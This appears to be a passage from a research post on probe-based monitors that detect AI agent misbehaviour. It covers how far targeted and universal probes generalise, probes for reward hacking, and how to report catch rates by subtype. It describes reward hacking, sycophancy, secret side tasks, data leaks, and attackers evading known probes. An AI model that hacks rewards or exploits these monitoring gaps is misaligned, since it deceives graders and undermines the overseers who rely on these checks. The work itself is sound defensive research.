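A universal probe misses a new kind of misbehavior to the extent that that kind lacks the component the known kinds share. The operator can retrain the probe with examples of the new kind, but this changes the scores for every other kind, so the operator has to test them all again. Someone reviewing an alarm also can't tell from it which kind of misbehavior to look for.

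Targeted probes do best on known kinds of a behavior, which supports Natarajan and colleagues' advice. They catch a new kind only if it resembles a known one. Once someone notices a new kind, the operator can add a twenty-first probe without retraining the others, but must raise every threshold slightly to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

The combined policy loses a few points on known kinds of misbehavior but catches more of a new kind than the targeted probes do. When the second check confirms an alarm that only the broad probe raised, the operator has a first example for training a new targeted probe, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a handful of examples can be enough to start with. The combined policy looks like the best of the three for an operator who can run a second check and expects new kinds of misbehavior. The case for it is weaker without a second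 check, because even the broad probe misses most of a new kind at the strict threshold.

These numbers depend on how much the kinds share, which an operator can estimate only by testing on kinds left out of training. The second check must also recognize the new kind. A language model with general instructions may do so, but a classifier trained on the same twenty kinds as the probes may miss it too.

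### Would a probe for reward hacking catch anything else?

A model hacks its reward when it gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Telling FIBS* cites two 2026 studies, by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bergen and colleagues, that used probes to detect reward hacking in coding environments. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that Bergen and colleagues' probes can catch hacks that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and that such probes are trained on the hacking itself. A probe trained this way has learned to separate hacked code from honest code, but that alone doesn't give us reason to expect it to detect an agent leaking a customer list.

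Reward hacking may be a mixed category. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a separate probe for each environment, including coding problems and medical chat, where sycophancy was one way to earn a high score. Exploiting a coding test and flattering a patient both deceive a grader, but they may have little else in common. The paper reports each probe's AUROC on the same test examples used to choose its layer, so the scores are probably a little too high. They also cover only the environment each probe was trained for.

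A monitor that works on a new model may not recognize a new kind of hack. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on a harmless version of a model and a version fine-tuned entirely on reward hacks. The researchers then tested it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 90% hacks. The hacks all came from the same collection, so this tests whether the monitor still works on models trained on fewer hacks, not whether it recognizes other kinds.

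*Breaking Bad* looks instead for a state that comes before the hack. It finds a direction for a task "going badly" without using any examples of hacking. Activations moved further along this direction as the number of failed attempts in the prompt rose, but not when an irrelevant number, the seconds a test run took, rose instead. A state like this might come before several kinds of misbehavior, since a stuck agent could cheat on a test or lie about the result. But a monitor based on this direction would presumably also flag honest agents whose tests keep failing.

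*Telling FIBS* is still the best evidence that a probe for one misbehavior can catch another. Its probes were trained on falsehoods and detected secret side tasks with the help of a question about the agent's conduct. The same method could catch a hacked test if the model knows it cheated. To show that a coding probe covers other misbehavior, researchers would need to test whether it transfers to lies, leaks and injected bank transfers.

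### How to report coverage

A probe that catches 90 of 100 bad actions could be catching about 90% of each subtype, or it could be catching every case of nine subtypes and missing a tenth entirely. An operator should therefore report the catch rate and the number of cases for each subtype, at the threshold used in deployment. The number of cases matters because even if the probe catches all 30 cases of a subtype, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

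The report should also name the worst subtype. Kramár and colleagues' ordinary attention probe had a weighted test error of 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but their separate figures for each test show that it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. The worst result needs a margin of error. If a probe catches 90% of each of twenty subtypes and the operator tests 50 cases of each, the lowest measured rate will average about 82% by chance alone.

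Those figures describe known subtypes. To estimate performance on new ones, the operator can report the average and worst catch rates on subtypes left out of training. This approach assumes that new subtypes will resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble one another. For a layered system, the operator should report these rates for both the probe alone and the whole system, since the second check can't catch what the probe misses.

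False alarms need the same breakdown by source. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, and the probe then flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A biologist using Claude would care more about the false alarm rate on scientific requests than about the overall rate.

People who know a probe is in use may try to evade it, so its catch rate on attacks written without that knowledge probably overstates its coverage.
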